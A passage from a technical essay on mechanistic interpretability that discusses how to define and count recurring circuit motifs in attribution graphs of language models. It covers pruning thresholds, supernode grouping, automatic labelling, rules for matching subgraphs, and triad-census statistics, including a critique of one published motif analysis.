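| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Moving from the loosest setting to the strictest removes 89% of the nodes and reduces completeness by a third. The strictest graph is much easier to read, but the 209 missing nodes could easily include a motif.

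In the invented graph, the influences are 0.8 for S, 0.45 for P, 0.4 for Q and 0.2 for the error node. S and P together account for 68% of the total, and adding Q brings it to 89%. At a threshold of 0.9, the pruned graph includes Q and the inhibitory edge from P. At the default of 0.8, pruning removes both, leaving a triangle in which S connects to O directly and through P. From the same run of the same model, a researcher using 0.9 would report inhibition, while one using 0.8 would report a feedforward loop.

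Real graphs are also sensitive to the pruning rule. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) took graphs for short factual prompts on two small models and pruned each one with nine combinations of node and edge thresholds. On average, two versions of the same graph shared only about a third of the edges that appeared in either.

A survey should therefore fix its thresholds before anyone looks at the graphs and use the same thresholds for every graph. Loosening a threshold when an expected step is missing, or tightening it when a graph is cluttered, would make expected motifs look more common in a survey, even though either adjustment seems harmless in a single case study. These adjustments would also distort comparisons between kinds of prompt, since people are more likely to look for a missing step in a geography question than in a line of dialogue.

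The same pruning threshold can also produce graphs of very different sizes in different tools. At a threshold of 0.7, the acronym graph has 27 nodes, while the graphs that Patel and colleagues built for Gemma-2-2B have about 585 features, probably in part because their per-layer transcoders repeat a concept in many layers. Public collections don't solve this problem, since Neuronpedia users can choose their own pruning settings, according to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*. Counting motifs across those graphs would require rebuilding them under the same pruning rule.

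### What the graphs leave out when attention is fixed

Even before pruning, a graph leaves out parts of the computation. The method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so a graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why the model attended to the source word. The graph also omits inactive features, which matter most for default-and-inhibit circuits.

Ameisen and colleagues give two examples in which the main question is why the model attended to a particular word, and the graph doesn't answer it. In one, they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and it continued with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier word to features that promote saying "Sally", and to the output. This shows that the model attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why. Earlier research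 on small transformers had already found the missing part, an attention head that finds a previous occurrence of the current word and copies whatever came next, so in this respect the graph explains less than the earlier work did.

The other prompt was a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model correctly answered B. In the graph, a feature for text that follows "(b)" leads to the answer "B", but the graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

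These two graphs are a serious problem for a survey. One prompt only requires repeating a name, while the other requires knowing a historical fact and comparing three options. With attention fixed, both graphs show the same short path from a feature on an earlier word to a feature that promotes an output. A researcher comparing them could easily record a "copying" motif in both.

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover attention patterns. How strongly a head attends from one position (the query) to another (the key) depends on a score, which the head computes by multiplying the residual streams at the two positions through a fixed matrix. If each residual stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

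score = Σ a(i) a(j) m(i, j) + terms for biases and errors

where i runs over the features at the query position, j runs over those at the key position, and m(i, j) is a fixed number for that head and that pair. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features made the head attend where it did. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge, so that a researcher knows which heads to examine.

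On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carried "Sally" forward combined two searches, one for any name and one for the names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the key side of those heads' attention, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". On the multiple-choice prompt, the heads attended to "correct answer" features, and more strongly when the context called for choosing an option. Moving these features from B to another option changed the model's answer. Error nodes partly hid the origin of the "correct answer" features.

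In another example, attention was the only clear difference between two graphs. Kamath and colleagues asked the model whether a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. Broadly similar "banana" features fed the judgement in both graphs, and the small differences between them didn't explain why one answer was yes and the other no. But one set of attention heads carried the information when the colour matched the fruit, and another set did when it didn't match. A survey would have to record which heads carry an edge to tell these two computations apart.

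The extension has two drawbacks. It uses features from sparse autoencoders, which break down the residual stream rather than imitating the MLP layers, so effects that pass through MLP layers are no longer linear and the edges may be more specific to a single prompt. The method also explains a head's score for one position at a time, although positions compete for attention and a head may attend to one word because something lowered the score of another. Neuronpedia now generates graphs with attention nodes for a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, using a related method from the research group OpenMOSS. Most published graphs still come from tools that hold attention fixed, including CLT-Forge. A survey that uses such a tool should record graphs like the "Sally" one as unexplained rather than as examples of copying.

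### Supernodes

Even pruned graphs are hard to compare feature by feature, because the same idea can appear as different features on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders made the problem worse, since their features were more specific. In a survey that required identical features, even something as simple as "say 'during'" would not count as recurring.

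Supernodes get round this by treating features with the same role as one node. The edge between two supernodes is a weighted average:

edge(S→T) = Σ e(t) A(t, S) / Σ e(t), summed over the features t in supernode T

Here A(t, S) is the share of t's input that comes from the features of S, and e(t) is the share that comes from outside T. The weights e(t) reduce the effect of features that mostly repeat other members of their own group. Suppose T has two features. One gets 60% of its input from S and the rest from other groups. The other gets 10% from S, 10% from other groups and 80% from its partner. A plain average would give an edge of 0.35, but the formula gives (1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1) / 1.2 = 0.52, because the second feature has only a fifth of the first's weight.

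Deciding which features belong together is the difficult part. Ameisen and colleagues group features that promote one another and push later nodes in the same direction, but otherwise choose groups to suit the claim they want to illustrate. On the "DAG" prompt, they grouped "Digital" features by their initial D, but on a prompt about cameras, the same features might belong in a group about technology. They tried clustering features automatically by output vectors and by edges, but no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed.

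This flexibility is reasonable for explaining one graph, but it can undermine comparisons between graphs, because a researcher looking for a two-hop lookup can nearly always find some features to put in a middle box. Manual grouping is also slow. At one to two hours per graph, a thousand graphs would take roughly six months to a year of full-time work.

### Three ways to label graphs automatically

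Researchers have since published at least three automatic methods, which differ mainly in the evidence they use to decide that two features belong together.

The simplest method is direct labelling, in which a language model sorts features using descriptions of them. Patel and colleagues give GPT-5 mini five texts that strongly activate a feature, and the tokens the feature most promotes and suppresses, and ask for a short description. They then have it form named groups from the descriptions of the 50 most influential features. It sorts the remaining features in batches of 50, then makes a final pass to merge, rename or drop groups. They don't give it the edges, or the layer and position of a feature, so it groups features by what they are about rather than what they do in the graph.

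Probe prompting tests how features behave on related texts. In the version that Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, describe, a language model picks out the main concepts of a prompt and writes four or five variations on it. The researchers run these through the model under study and record where each feature is most active. Fixed rules then sort features into four types:

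- features for a single word, such as "Texas"
- features for a family of related words
- features active across much of the text, which seem to represent a relation such as "containing"
- features in the later layers that are active on small words such as "is" and promote a particular word that follows

Features with the same type and name form a supernode. Testing a feature on variations of the prompt can correct a misleading first impression. On the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature was active on "is" and looked like a detector for that word. On the variations, it was active on "is", "the" and "as", but only just before "capital", so its role was to promote saying "capital".

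ADAG, the system from Arora and colleagues, groups neurons by what they do. For each neuron and prompt, it calculates how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron raised or lowered each likely output. Two neurons count as similar only if they match on both. ADAG averages the similarity over the prompts where both neurons appear, then uses a standard algorithm to divide the neurons into clusters. The researcher sets the number of clusters by hand. One language model then writes descriptions of each cluster, and another predicts the cluster's measured effects from the description alone. Arora and colleagues have good reason to look beyond the text near the point of activation, because the eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activity only in the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

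All three groups of researchers compared their results with human work, using different tests:

| Method | Test | Automatic | Human | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct labelling | Pick the one feature in ten that belongs to a group, given its description | 80.8% | 66.6% | 22.1% |
| Direct labelling | Pick the five texts in ten that activate the group | 81.7% | 81.8% | 54.7% |
| Probe prompting | Change the predicted capital to Austin, starting from 49 other states | 40 of 49 | 38 of 49 | 0 of 49 |
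| ADAG | Correlation between predicted and measured input effects | 0.774 | 0.779 | – |
| ADAG | Correlation between predicted and measured output effects | 0.812 | 0.648 | – |

The automatic methods do about as well as people or better, but some of the comparisons favour the automatic methods. Direct labelling groups features by their written descriptions, and its first test is whether another model can match those descriptions to the group. Human annotators may have grouped features for reasons that the descriptions don't mention, such as where the features sit in the graph. In the ADAG tests, the language model's score is the best of 20 attempts at each description.

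Patel and colleagues ran direct labelling on about 200 addition problems. Earlier work had identified the main pathways for this task, but only 12 of the 1,885 supernodes had names that referred to any arithmetic mechanism. Most of the others named a digit or symbol in the problem, or a number the model might output. Yet in a sample of 20 of these graphs, another model picked out the right feature 87% of the time. They conclude that these tests measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals anything about how the model works.

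Probe prompting has the strongest test, because the test changes the model's behaviour. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the supernodes for one answer and boosted those for another. The model switched answers for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of US states, 77.8% of pairs of books, 41.7% of pairs of products and 18.9% of pairs of paintings. Random features, matched for number and layer, switched the answer for at most 7.6% of pairs in any domain. For each pair, the researchers kept the best of several combinations of supernodes and strengths, but they did the same for the random features. The main limitation is that all four domains are two-hop lookups, so the results don't show how well the four types of feature would describe a line of dialogue or a refusal.

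ADAG sets the similarity of two neurons to zero if they never appear in the same graph, which is a drawback for surveys of varied prompts. It does little harm on a hundred questions about capitals, because their graphs share many neurons. But one neuron might supply evidence against a default on a question about an athlete, while a different neuron does the same on a question about a drug. If the two never appear together, ADAG cannot directly detect that they play the same role, and its clusters will tend to group neurons by the subject of the prompt. That would bias a survey against finding motifs that recur across tasks.

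Direct labelling is probably the most practical starting point for a large survey of unselected text, because it costs at most about 60 cents a graph and needs no template. It would make sense to check a random sample of the labels with the intervention test from probe prompting.

### How labels mislead

Some labelling errors change the motif as well as the name of a node. For example, Ameisen and colleagues first took the "6 + 9" feature for a detector of sums ending in 5. The mistake is natural because the sum does end in 5 whenever the feature is active, but the feature is inactive for other sums ending in 5, such as 7 + 8.

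In the graph, the "6 + 9" feature feeds a separate feature for sums ending in 5. With the wrong label, the two features have the same description, so any method that groups features by description would merge them. This would turn a lookup followed by a result into a single step, removing the structure that a survey of motifs is meant to find.

The Texas law feature in the catalogue by Lindsey and colleagues can cause the opposite problem. It serves as "Texas" on the Dallas prompt, but an accurate general description of it would mention the law. A labeller working only from that description might set the feature aside as irrelevant, and the intermediate step of the lookup would then look weaker than it is, or disappear.

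Such errors are probably not rare. In one of Patel and colleagues' tests, a language model given the evidence for a feature chose the right description from ten candidates 79.9% of the time. This test doesn't directly measure how many labels are wrong, but if one in five were wrong and the errors were independent, a motif with three single-feature nodes would have all three labels right only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

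### Labelling without sight of the hypothesis

The Texas example suggests that labellers should see the prompt, since they can't judge a feature's role without it. But the prompt also reveals what they are supposed to find. A person or language model given "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" can infer that Texas should be the intermediate step, and will tend to interpret an ambiguous feature as "Texas". In direct labelling, GPT-5 mini receives the prompt and the model's three most likely outputs, with instructions to drop groups that have no clear link to the prompt's "reasoning chain" or the output, keep intermediate reasoning steps, and leave out nearly all grammatical features. These instructions suit a readable diagram, but in a survey they would favour multi-hop lookup and hide motifs that involve grammar.

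The best solution is to label in two stages. In the first, a labeller describes every feature from its example texts and its effects on outputs, without seeing the prompt under study. This only has to be done once for each transcoder, so a feature has the same description in every graph. In the second, another labeller sees the prompt, the descriptions and the edges, and records what each group of features does. This labeller shouldn't know which motifs the survey is counting or what result the researchers expect. The second labeller can count a "Texas law" feature as "Texas", but records the change so that readers can check how many motifs depend on such reinterpretations.

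It is also easy to test whether a labeller is reading the graph or guessing from the prompt, by presenting the text about Dallas with features from an unrelated prompt's graph. If the labeller still reports a "Texas" group, the label must have come from the text. A survey could mix a few dozen of these false graphs with the real ones and report how often the labeller found each motif in each set. If the labeller found a two-hop lookup in 30% of the real graphs and 10% of the false ones, up to a third of the apparent lookups might be produced by the labelling.

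## Deciding when two subgraphs are the same motif

Once graphs have labels, researchers need a rule for deciding when subgraphs from two different graphs are the same motif. In the same set of graphs, a motif's frequency can be near zero under one rule and near 100% under another. Researchers can require the same features, the same wiring, the same roles, or the same response to an intervention, listed from strictest to loosest about the motif's parts. Two subgraphs that pass a stricter rule can still fail a looser one. For example, the triangles in the "DAG" and "Austin" graphs have the same wiring but different roles.

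### Shared features

The strictest rule requires the same features with the same edges between them. Exact identity is rare, so researchers usually measure overlap instead. The Jaccard overlap of two sets of features, F and G, is the number of features in both divided by the number in at least one:

J(F, G) = |F ∩ G| / |F ∪ G|

The same formula works for edges. Two people will get the same value if they use the same transcoder and pruning rule, and identify each feature by its layer and its number within that layer, regardless of token position. They should compare only the features in the candidate motif, because whole graphs also share many uninformative features. It also helps to report the fraction of the smaller set that is in the larger one, because a set of 30 features contained entirely in a set of 120 has a Jaccard overlap of only 0.25.

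Even very similar prompts can produce graphs with low overlap. Lindsey and colleagues traced both the Dallas prompt and "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is", and they call the two graphs analogous, with California in place of Texas and Sacramento in place of Austin. Suppose each graph has five groups of features, and only the groups for "capital" and for saying the name of a capital appear in both. The graphs then share two of eight distinct groups, an overlap of 0.25, although the model seems to do the same thing both times.

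Matching subgraphs by shared features also undercounts motifs, because transcoders often learn many narrow features instead of one general one (feature splitting). This is why no feature was active on all twelve of the "during" prompts. Ameisen and colleagues also describe feature absorption, in which narrow features take over some of a general feature's cases. This could leave a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles, and a motif that included it would seem to disappear on prompts about those two cities.

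The "during" test is strict, though, because a feature active on 80% of such prompts would be active on all twelve in a random sample only 7% of the time (0.8¹²). The test shows that the transcoder had no universal feature for saying "during", but many features could still recur on a large share of the prompts.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge* has evidence of this partial recurrence in Gemma-2-2B. Each graph explains a probe's score rather than an output token. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept, such as toxicity, in the model's internal state. Graphs for the same concept shared few features overall, but the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. This is compatible with the "during" result, because a feature can be much more common than average and still be absent from most prompts. For example, three of the features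 that helped predict truthfulness were each active on only 14 to 21 of 100 prompts.

The comparison with random features also favors the top features. The researchers chose these because their presence or absence predicted the probe's score, and a feature that rarely appears can't predict much. Some of the recurrence comes from the source of the prompts. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared on 87 of 100 prompts but was almost equally active on positive and negative film reviews, so it probably detects film reviews rather than sentiment.

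Graphs for different concepts barely overlap. Even the graphs for truthfulness and reasoning, the closest pair in meaning, had an average overlap below 0.07 at every combination of layers, whereas graphs for a single prompt at neighbouring layers overlapped by about 0.9 from the intermediate layers onwards. So although high overlap is good evidence that the model reuses the same parts, low overlap is poor evidence that it is doing something different. A survey that relied on shared features would tend to make motifs appear to follow subject matter even if they don't.

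### Matching wiring

Two subgraphs have the same wiring if their nodes can be paired one-to-one so that all the edges correspond, with the same directions and signs. Mathematicians call such a pairing an isomorphism. It does not depend on labels, so a computer can check it without human judgement.

*Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* (Levy and Bechtel, 2013) argues that a pattern of causal connections can explain how a mechanism will behave without any details of its parts, using the network motifs of biology as its example. This is a good argument for matching subgraphs by shape. It is convincing for gene networks, where experiments have tied particular patterns to particular functions, but the link between shape and function still needs evidence in attribution graphs.

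Without such a link, matching subgraphs by wiring alone counts too many as the same motif, because few small shapes exist. Three connected nodes in a graph without loops can form only four shapes: a chain, a fork from one source to two targets, two sources that meet at one target, and a triangle. Distinguishing positive from negative edges raises the number to 18. A pruned graph with 55 nodes contains 26,235 sets of three nodes, so two such graphs will nearly always have some shapes in common. Comparing the counts with those expected by chance can show that a shape is unusually frequent, but not that two instances of it do the same job.

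Wiring also depends on how researchers group features. In the acronym graph, "Digital" features activate features for saying D, which activate features for saying "DAG". If a researcher merges the last two groups into one supernode, the path loses a step, which changes the subgraph's shape. Even a rule that ignores supernode labels therefore needs a fixed way of forming supernodes.

### Matching roles

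To compare roles, researchers need a template, which is a small graph whose nodes are roles. A template for two-hop lookup might have three roles (an entity in the prompt, a related entity that the prompt doesn't name, and the answer) with a positive edge from each to the next. The template fits a prompt's graph if there is a map f from its nodes to different supernodes in the graph such that

label(f(v)) = role(v), for every node v in the template

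sign(f(u) → f(v)) = sign(u → v), for every edge u → v in the template

Two subgraphs are the same role motif if one template fits both. A supernode can contain any number of features, so feature splitting interferes less with matching. Extra edges that aren't in the template don't prevent a match, such as the direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin" features that Lindsey and colleagues found alongside the path through Texas.

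In *Mechanisms, Types, and Abstractions*, the philosopher Overton (2011) similarly defines a mechanism as an abstraction that relates types of entity and types of activity, modeled on a directed graph. Overton distinguishes this abstraction from the particular causal chains that instantiate it. In these terms, an attribution graph records one causal chain, and a template describes a type.

The rule's weakness is that somebody has to supply the labels, and more than one set may fit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Méloux and colleagues that listed all the possible explanations of small networks trained on Boolean functions. A single circuit often had several valid interpretations.

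The result also depends on the grain of the description, meaning how specific the roles are. Suppose a model completes "The creator of Sherlock Holmes was born in" with "Edinburgh", by way of Arthur Conan Doyle. Three descriptions of a chain then give three different counts:

| Description | Dallas → Texas → Austin | Holmes → Conan Doyle → Edinburgh | "Digital" → D → "DAG" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leads to B, which leads to C | Fits | Fits | Fits |
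| An entity leads to a related entity, which leads to a fact about it | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| A city leads to its state, which leads to the state's capital | Fits | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |

The loosest description fits almost any graph, since most paths run from token features through more abstract features to output features. High agreement between labellers doesn't rule out this problem, because two people who each report a motif in 95% of graphs will agree on about 90% of the graphs by chance.

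A better check is to list, before the survey, prompts that the model should be able to complete without the motif. For example, "The capital of Texas is" requires only one lookup, so a template for two-hop lookup is too broad if it also matches this prompt's graph. A template that matches only graphs for questions about state capitals is too narrow to test whether the motif appears in different tasks.

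### Matching response to an intervention

The last rule compares what happens when researchers change the nodes, whatever the nodes are made of. They suppress each role i in turn, measure every other role j, and calculate the relative change:

R(i, j) = (new activation of j − old activation of j) / old activation of j

They then record each result as a fall, a rise or no real change, using a cutoff chosen in advance, such as 20%. The full set of results is the subgraph's causal profile. Two subgraphs match if the same interventions on corresponding roles give the same results. Lindsey and colleagues' experiments on the Dallas prompt give this partial profile:

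| Suppressed features | "Texas" | Say a capital | Say "Austin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | Fall | No real change | Fall |
| "capital" | No real change | Fall | Fall |

The entries that show no real change are the most informative. Suppressing almost anything that contributes to an answer weakens the answer, so a profile of the output alone would be as uninformative as "A leads to B, which leads to C".

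Researchers can also swap features between prompts. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features from the Oakland prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the two groups of features play the same role, because one works in place of the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), the philosopher Stuart Glennan proposed a similar requirement in 1996, that it should be possible in principle to take a part out of a mechanism and consider its properties in another context.

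The swaps that replaced Texas with something other than a US state needed stronger activation than the others, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these replacements may fit the circuit less naturally. A survey should set the permitted strengths in advance, because more pairs will pass if researchers can keep raising the strength until a swap works.

Makou and colleagues found that circuits can look very different and still respond in nearly the same way. They gave five small models a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and has to continue with D. They varied how common the words were in the training data, and used an automatic method to find the connections between attention heads and MLP layers that the task required. In the largest model, the average edge overlap was only 0.385 between circuits found with different samples of equally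 common words, and 0.366 between circuits found with words from different frequency bands. Someone comparing only the edges would take these circuits for many different mechanisms.

Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered. They took the connections that appeared in the circuits for only one band, added them to the connections common to all the circuits, and measured how much the accuracy improved:

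transfer efficiency = average gain on the other bands / gain on the connections' own band

Connections specialised for one band would score well below 1. The averages for the five models ranged from 0.81 to 0.97, so the supposedly specific connections helped almost as much in the other bands. As a control, the same procedure was run on small models trained to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and there it did detect a difference. Having few edges in common is therefore not enough to conclude that two circuits are different motifs.

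This evidence applies only indirectly to attribution graphs, because the circuits consisted of whole attention heads and MLP layers, and features inside them could still be specialised. Measured accuracy was also up to 85 percentage points higher when Makou and colleagues left on all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit, instead of only the chosen ones. A circuit can therefore pass this coarser test by relying on connections that aren't part of it.

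Matching by response can overcount motifs if the profile leaves out the intermediate steps, since different computations can produce similar behaviour. Makou and colleagues cite work by Mahaut and Franzon in which models repeated text in superficially similar ways but with qualitatively different internal computations. Matching by response can also undercount motifs, because other heads sometimes compensate when researchers disable an important attention head, so a real connection may seem to have no effect.

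### The four rules on three pairs

The table applies all four rules to three pairs of subgraphs. The Dallas and Oakland prompts share a template. The Dallas and Holmes prompts come from different domains but supposedly have the same roles. The "Austin" and "DAG" triangles have the same shape but different functions. The Holmes example is invented, so its entries are predictions.

| Rule | Dallas and Oakland | Dallas and Holmes | "Austin" and "DAG" triangles |
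|---|---|---|---|
| Shared features | Partial match, mainly in features about capitals | Little or no match | Not comparable, because the models differ |
| Wiring | Match | Match, if the supernodes are equally broad | Match |
| Roles | Match | Match, unless the roles mention cities and states | No match, unless the roles are very vague |
| Response | Match, since the swap gives "Sacramento" | Match, if swapping Conan Doyle for Agatha Christie gives "Torquay" | Match under simple suppression, but probably not under a well-chosen swap |

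A suitable swap for the triangles would keep the initial letter the same. Replacing the "Texas" features with "Tennessee" features should change the answer from "Austin" to "Nashville", whereas replacing "Digital" with "Domestic" should leave "DAG" unchanged. Suppression alone might not reveal this difference, because it would weaken the later features and the output in both graphs.

The Dallas and Holmes pair is the most important case for deciding whether motifs recur across tasks, and looking for shared features is nearly useless in that case. Matching by wiring is too easy a test to pass, and matching by roles depends on the labeller's judgement. The most sensible approach is to propose a motif by its roles and then confirm it by how the subgraphs respond to interventions.

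### Are role names human categories?

"Planning", "default" and "evidence" describe things that people do or use. A researcher who sorts graphs under such names may only be replacing one set of human categories, the tasks, with another. Finding the new categories everywhere would then be unsurprising, because the researcher imposed them on the graphs.

A causal profile can define a role, so the role's name doesn't matter. Birardi and Paulo describe how Hanna and Ameisen (2026) defined planning this way when they studied whether models plan rhyming words. Hanna and Ameisen set two falsifiable conditions: the model has to represent the word before writing it, and this representation has to have a causal effect on the word. A survey could call this pattern "type 7" instead of "planning" and count the same cases. A useful check on any definition is to replace the role names with numbers and see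 whether two people can still apply it.

This reply fits the philosopher James Woodward's well-known account of mechanisms, which does not depend on what the parts are called. Woodward, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, requires a model of a mechanism to describe parts whose behaviour follows generalisations that remain true under intervention. It must be possible to change these generalisations independently, and the model must show how the output would vary as a result.

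But a causal profile still depends partly on human choices. According to the encyclopedia, every mechanism is a mechanism of some phenomenon, which determines what belongs to the mechanism. For a whole attribution graph, the phenomenon is one output token, which doesn't presuppose a human task. But a motif is only part of a graph, so somebody has to choose what that part is supposed to do, where it ends and which interventions to try. In *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, the philosopher Craver (2009) argues that convention enters "partly but ineliminably" into deciding when two mechanisms are of the same type and where one ends and another begins.

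If Craver is right, any definition of a motif will partly reflect the researchers' choices. A survey can still be informative, because researchers can make those choices before they see the graphs, and whether the chosen pattern then appears in graphs for geography, literature and refusal prompts depends on the model.

A harder case is a pair of subgraphs with the same causal profile but different parts. Suppose suppressing one set of features stops two-hop lookups about states but not about authors, while suppressing another set does the reverse. These could be two instances of one motif or two separate motifs. *Dissociable realization and kind splitting* (Craver, 2004) examines a parallel argument in neuroscience. Memory for facts and memory for skills can be disrupted independently, which suggests they have different physical bases, or realizers. If a natural kind can have only one realizer,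 a premise Craver calls "No Dissociable Realization", then memory must be at least two kinds. Craver argues that finding two realizers doesn't always mean scientists should split a kind.

Whether two subgraphs count as the same motif should depend on how the count will be used. Someone who wants to know whether disabling one lookup would disable others needs to count subgraphs that use different features separately. There is good reason to group them when studying how the model usually combines facts. A survey can serve both purposes by counting motifs by role and response, and separately reporting the feature overlap between instances.

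### A definition to fix in advance

Researchers could adopt the following definition before building any graphs. Its thresholds are suggestions, but they should stay the same throughout a survey.

A motif is a template of roles connected by positive or negative edges, together with a causal profile that predicts what will change, and what won't, when researchers suppress or swap the features in each role. The definition of a role may refer to the prompt and the output in general terms, but not to a subject such as geography or a task such as factual recall. Part of a graph is a confirmed instance if it meets three conditions:

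1. Two people working separately match the same supernodes to the same roles, with a different supernode for each role. They use labels from someone who didn't know which motif the survey was looking for.
2. Every edge in the template is present with the right sign, and supplies at least 10% of its target's total input, ignoring signs.
3. Interventions at strengths set in advance give every result that the causal profile predicts, including the predictions of no real change.

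If a subgraph meets the first two conditions but nobody has tested it by intervention, it is a candidate, and the survey should count it separately from the confirmed instances. A subgraph is a non-instance if any of these is true:

- One of the roles is empty, even if the model gives the answer that the motif would produce.
- A required edge is missing, too weak or of the wrong sign.
- An intervention contradicts the profile, for example because swapping the intermediate entity leaves the answer unchanged.
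- The template fits only after someone regroups or relabels the supernodes to make it fit.

The survey should record a case as unreadable, rather than as a non-instance, if error nodes supply more than half of the input to any role or if the crucial step lies in an attention pattern that the graph takes as given.

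## Counting small wiring patterns against chance

A computer can count every small wiring pattern in a large set of graphs, but the counts alone mean little, because random graphs also contain many triangles. In 2002 Alon's laboratory at the Weizmann Institute published a method for comparing such counts with chance, and tried it on networks of genes, neurons, species and web pages. The one known application of the method to attribution graphs found much the same profile of patterns in every kind of task, but almost certainly used the wrong randomised graphs for comparison.

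### The triad census

Three nodes in a directed graph can be connected in 16 ways, 13 of which link all three. A triad census lists how often each pattern occurs. Each pattern has a standard code whose three digits count the pairs of nodes connected in both directions, in one direction and not at all. For example, the manual for igraph, a network analysis library, lists 021C as the chain A → B → C.

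The code 030T means the feedforward loop, in which A has an edge to B, B has an edge to C, and A also has an edge directly to C. This is the triangle from the "DAG" and "Austin" graphs. The loop is coherent if the direct edge affects C in the same direction as the path through B.

To find out how many of each pattern to expect by chance, researchers shuffle the graph. They pick two edges at random, U → V and X → Y, and swap their targets to get U → Y and X → V. After thousands of swaps the wiring is random, but every node has as many incoming and outgoing edges as before. They make many randomised graphs in this way and calculate a z-score for each pattern:

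z = (count in the real graph − average count in the randomised graphs) / standard deviation in the randomised graphs

The gene network of *E. coli*, with 424 nodes and 519 edges, has 40 feedforward loops. Randomised versions of the network had 7 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3, and the z-score was 10. In food webs, feedforward loops were less common than expected by chance.

A high z-score doesn't always mean a large difference. If a graph has 20,000 feedforward loops and its randomised versions average 19,500 with a standard deviation of 20, z is 25, although the real graph has only 2.6% more. In their *Supplementary Web material*, Milo and colleagues therefore required a motif to be at least 10% more common than in the randomised networks and to appear at least four times with entirely different nodes.

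Z-scores also tend to grow with the size of the graph. To compare networks of different sizes, Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues, in *Superfamilies of Evolved and Designed Networks*, introduced the significance profile in 2004. It divides each z-score by the length of the whole list of z-scores:

SP(i) = z(i) / √(Σ z(j)²), summed over all patterns j

The similarity of two profiles is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, which is 1 for identical profiles and −1 for opposite ones.

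### Ninety-nine graphs from Neuronpedia

*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026), a Neuronpedia newsletter, introduced circuit-motifs, a tool by Michael J. Kenney. Kenney had used it to run a triad census on 99 Neuronpedia graphs in nine categories, including arithmetic, code, creative writing and safety, comparing each graph with 1,000 randomised versions of it.

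These results need caution because nobody seems to have reproduced them. Kenney submitted them to an online forum, whose automatic filter rejected the post under a rule against text written or heavily assisted by language models, though the rejection doesn't make the numbers wrong. The post also contains at least one error. It describes 021C as a fork (one node with edges to two others), but 021C is a chain.

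Kenney reports that feedforward loops were more common than chance in all 99 graphs, with an average z-score of 25.7. Chains were more common than chance in 97% of the graphs, with an average z-score of 19.8. The similarity between the profiles of any two task categories ranged from 0.90 to 0.998. Kenney takes this as evidence that all the tasks share a basic wiring pattern.

Which of the two patterns scored higher depended on the type of transcoder. Kenney compared graphs built with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders for 21 prompts on Claude Haiku. The feedforward loop had the highest score in all 21 per-layer graphs, but the chain scored higher in 13 of the 21 cross-layer graphs.

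### Patterns that cannot occur

Attribution graphs have no cycles, so only four of the 13 connected three-node patterns can occur in them: the chain, the fork, the meeting pair (two sources with one target) and the feedforward loop. The other nine contain a cycle or a two-way edge.

Kenney nevertheless reports strongly negative z-scores for these impossible patterns, averaging −15 to −17 for five of them. The real graphs contain none of these patterns, so a z-score can be negative only if the randomised graphs contain some. If the randomised graphs had no cycles either, every count would be zero and the z-score would be zero divided by zero. But Kenney describes a shuffle that keeps every edge pointing from an earlier layer to a later one, which rules out cycles, so the description and the z-scores can't both be right. The laboratory's original shuffle doesn't explain the result either, because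 it forbids any swap that would create a new two-way edge.

The positive z-scores have the same problem. In a graph without cycles, the numbers of edges at each node fix the counts of the other three connected patterns once the number of feedforward loops, F, is known:

chains = Σ in(v) × out(v) − F

forks = Σ out(v) × (out(v) − 1) / 2 − F

meeting pairs = Σ in(v) × (in(v) − 1) / 2 − F

in(v) and out(v) are the numbers of incoming and outgoing edges at node v, and each sum runs over all nodes. The first sum counts every path of two edges. In each feedforward loop, one such path also has an edge directly from its start to its end, so it isn't a plain chain. The other two formulas work the same way.

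A shuffle that preserves the edge counts doesn't change the sums. If it also keeps the graph free of cycles, every extra feedforward loop means exactly one chain fewer, so the z-scores for the two patterns must be equal and opposite. Kenney's averages of 25.7 and 19.8 are both positive, which is impossible under the shuffle described. The most likely explanation is that the program let edges point backwards. The code is public, so anyone could settle this by checking its randomised graphs for cycles.

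Allowing backward edges in the randomised graphs would make feedforward loops look more overrepresented than they are. The three edges of a triangle can point in eight combinations of directions, of which six are feedforward loops and two are cycles. In a graph without cycles, every triangle is a feedforward loop. A randomised graph with the same number of triangles but random edge directions would have a quarter fewer feedforward loops on average.

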